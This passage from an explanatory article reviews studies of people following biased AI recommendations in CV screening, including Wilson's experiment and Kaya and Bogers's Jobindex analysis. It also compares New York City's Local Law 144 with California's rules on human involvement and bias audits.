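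The professionals may have had a reason to ignore the warning. They earned money for choosing strong performers, and the generic AI predicted performance more accurately in the researchers' tests, so someone could know that it discriminated and follow it anyway. The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants and found that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such overseers may lack fitting intentions rather than knowledge, and training them to recognise bias would not help much.

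The participants also wanted guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. An employer can provide guidance by listing acceptable reasons for overriding it, such as experience that the system doesn't recognise. Feedback is harder to provide, because the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who compare two applicants at a time. It did not test an overseer who sees selection rates and can have the system changed. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regular monitoring for bias, and suggest reviewing people's overrides as well as the AI's recommendations.

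### Choosing among equals

Wilson and colleagues tested stronger biases. In their experiment, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers made the candidates they wanted to compare about equally qualified, and used names and memberships of student or cultural groups to signal whether each candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. All the candidates were men.

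Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched or contradicted common American stereotypes about race and status, which suggests they were following the AI rather than using it to justify prejudices they already had.

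Because the candidates were about equally good, the AI could discriminate without recommending anyone unsuitable. A participant who checked each recommended CV against the job would have found nothing wrong, because the AI discriminated only in which of several good candidates it kept choosing.

Previous experience with hiring or AI did not protect participants from the AI's influence. In some conditions, its recommendations could sway even those who thought they were poor or unimportant. Before screening the CVs, some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they associated race with social status. Taking the test led to a 13% increase in the selection of candidates who went against the stereotype. That is useful but modest compared with the influence of the AI, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last through a recruiter's working week.

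### Recruiters who search beyond the list

The most encouraging evidence comes from Kaya and Bogers's analysis of 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. The company's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, which hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender. An AI system first shows them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip before searching for themselves.

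The AI's lists were the least fair by gender. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations produced fairer lists, and those who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest. Lists also became fairer as recruiters deliberated more.

The Danish recruiters could look for people the AI had left out, which participants in the experiments could not do. To do the same, the recruiter at the logistics company would have to search the 900 applications below her cut-off, for instance for anyone with five years' experience of planning shifts. She would then find the carer in 340th place without reading every CV.

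Kaya and Bogers' results don't prove that the combination caused the improvement. Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or how difficult the job seemed, so the two sets of jobs may have differed in other ways. The study also covers whom recruiters contacted, not whom employers hired. In addition, Kaya works for Jobindex. An employer could test whether the combination helps by randomly choosing for which vacancies recruiters must search beyond the list.

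A better AI system might also make recruiters less inclined to search. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua, who found signs that recruiters "fall asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

### What employment rules ask of a person

In April 2025 Wilson and Caliskan, in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, observed that few laws required audits of hiring systems. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is one of them. California has taken a different approach, with one set of rules on discrimination and another on privacy. They ask for different things:

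| Rule | Must a person take part? | Must she be able to change the result? | Must anyone audit the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | No | Yes, an independent auditor, no more than a year before the employer uses the tool |
| California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025 | No | No | No, but testing for bias can count in an employer's favour in court |
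| California's privacy rules, which apply to existing systems from January 2027 | No, but her involvement can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions | Yes, for her involvement to count | No independent audit, but the business must assess the risks |

New York's auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the invented table, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 67% and keep using the tool, although the figure may help someone who sues for discrimination. The audit covers only the tool, so an employer with a fair tool could report good ratios even if its recruiters overrode the tool to favour their compatriots.

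The New York law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a recruiter treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors, the employer may not need an audit. But people in the experiments followed biased advice even when they had a low opinion of it, so a recruiter who honestly reports that the score was a minor factor can be wrong.

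California's privacy rules set more specific requirements for the human reviewer, whose involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the AI's output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves the first 100 names without reading their CVs would not meet this standard. If she reads those CVs carefully, she might meet it for the shortlisted applicants, but it is hard to see how she could have analysed the 900 applications she never opened.

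California's civil rights rules apply even when an AI system only helps a person decide, so employers can't avoid them by involving a recruiter in the decision. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years. This preserves the data for any applicant, regulator or auditor who wants to look for a pattern of discrimination, though it doesn't require anyone to look.

In September 2026 California also adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Such a law requires some human involvement, but how much it protects workers depends on what the person has to do. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a man because he has been slow for two weeks. He may lose his job because of a broken scanner if his manager only has to confirm the recommendation. If she has to investigate first, she can ask him what happened. A recruiter with 1,000 applications can rarely do that.

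Even a manager who investigates every case properly may not notice that the system recommends firing women twice as often as men. An audit like the one required by New York City's Local Law 144 could reveal this, but that law covers only hiring and promotion.
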